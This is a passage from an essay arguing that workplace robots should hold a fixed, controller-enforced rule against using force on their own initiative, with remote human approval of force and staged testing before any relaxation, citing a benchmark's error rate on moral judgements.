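The case for fixed rules is strongest when judgement fails. A confused model is more likely to follow a rule such as "do not exit the fenced area" because it doesn't have to decide what is good or who started a fight. Sermanet and colleagues add that small, fast models may lack the knowledge needed for such judgements, and that people can inspect written rules, change them and refer to them when something goes wrong. Workers can also plan around a robot that they know always backs away, whereas one that weighs each case afresh may surprise them. A company that has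 to write down when its robots may touch people can't easily blame the robot afterwards.

Robots should have less room for judgement when a mistake would do more harm. "Good Person" still did not match people's judgements in about one case in nine. That error rate is acceptable for choosing between waiting and taking another aisle, because either choice does little harm, but it is far too high for deciding whom to push. The everyday error rate may be lower, since many benchmark questions are deliberately difficult, but a real fight is also a difficult case.

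Robots at work should therefore have a fixed rule against using force on their own initiative, preferably one that the motor controller enforces, and use judgement to choose among harmless responses. A robot that follows this rule may stand by in the rare attack where a push would have saved someone. Letting a trained security officer approve force remotely would reduce that risk. Employers should relax the rule further only after robots pass tests that include real shoves, staged fights and innocent people who look like attackers.
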